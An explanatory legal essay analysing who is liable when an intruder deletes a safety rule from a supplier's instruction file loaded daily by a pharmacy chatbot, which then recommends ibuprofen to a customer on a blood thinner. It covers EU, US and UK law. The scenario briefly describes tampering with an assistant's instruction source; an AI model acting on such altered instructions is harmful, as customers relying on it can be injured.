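Suppose a supplier in the EU writes instruction files for pharmacies. A pharmacy chain's website has an assistant that runs on another company's language model and loads the supplier's file every morning. One rule in the file requires the assistant to ask what other medicines a customer takes before it recommends a painkiller. In March 2028, an intruder breaks into the supplier's server and deletes that rule. The next day, the assistant recommends ibuprofen to a customer who takes a blood thinner, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

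The intruder has committed a crime and owes the customer compensation, but the police may never identify him, so she would probably seek compensation from the companies.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, would help an injured customer. Under it, a manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, even if nobody proves negligence. Software counts as a product, and poor security can make it defective. An intruder's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the customer.

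It is unsettled whether the supplier's file is a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so the supplier could argue that it sold a page of advice in plain English. The customer could answer that the file was a component of the assistant, because it was meant to control what the assistant did. Her argument seems stronger to me, but a court would have to decide. The Cyber Resilience Act raises the same problem, because it defines software as computer code. If the court ruled that the file was not a product, the customer would have to prove under national law that the supplier had been careless with its server.

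The pharmacy chain is easier to hold liable. It offered the assistant under its own name, so it may count as the manufacturer of the whole assistant. It may also have been negligent if it loaded a new file every day without checking a signature or testing the result. Blaming the software would probably fail as a defence. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information that its website chatbot gave a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. However, nobody had tampered with that chatbot. If the pharmacy had to pay damages, it could try to recover them from the supplier, depending on their contract.

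The developer of the language model probably owes nothing, since nobody had altered the model and it followed its instructions. The customer might argue that a safe model should ask about other medicines without being told to, but the developer could reply that it did not sell the model as a pharmacist.

The AI Act would add little in March 2028. The assistant might be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, but Article 15 would not apply to such a device until August. After that, the assistant's provider and the supplier would also need a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The agreement could settle in advance who signs the file and who must warn whom about a break-in.

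In the United States, the customer's claim would depend on her state's law, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software sold by itself. In either country, she might have to prove that the pharmacy or the supplier had been careless.

Wherever she sued, she would need to show which version of the file the assistant had loaded that morning. By the time she left hospital, the supplier might already have restored the missing rule. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, and a log of every change to the file would be its best evidence.
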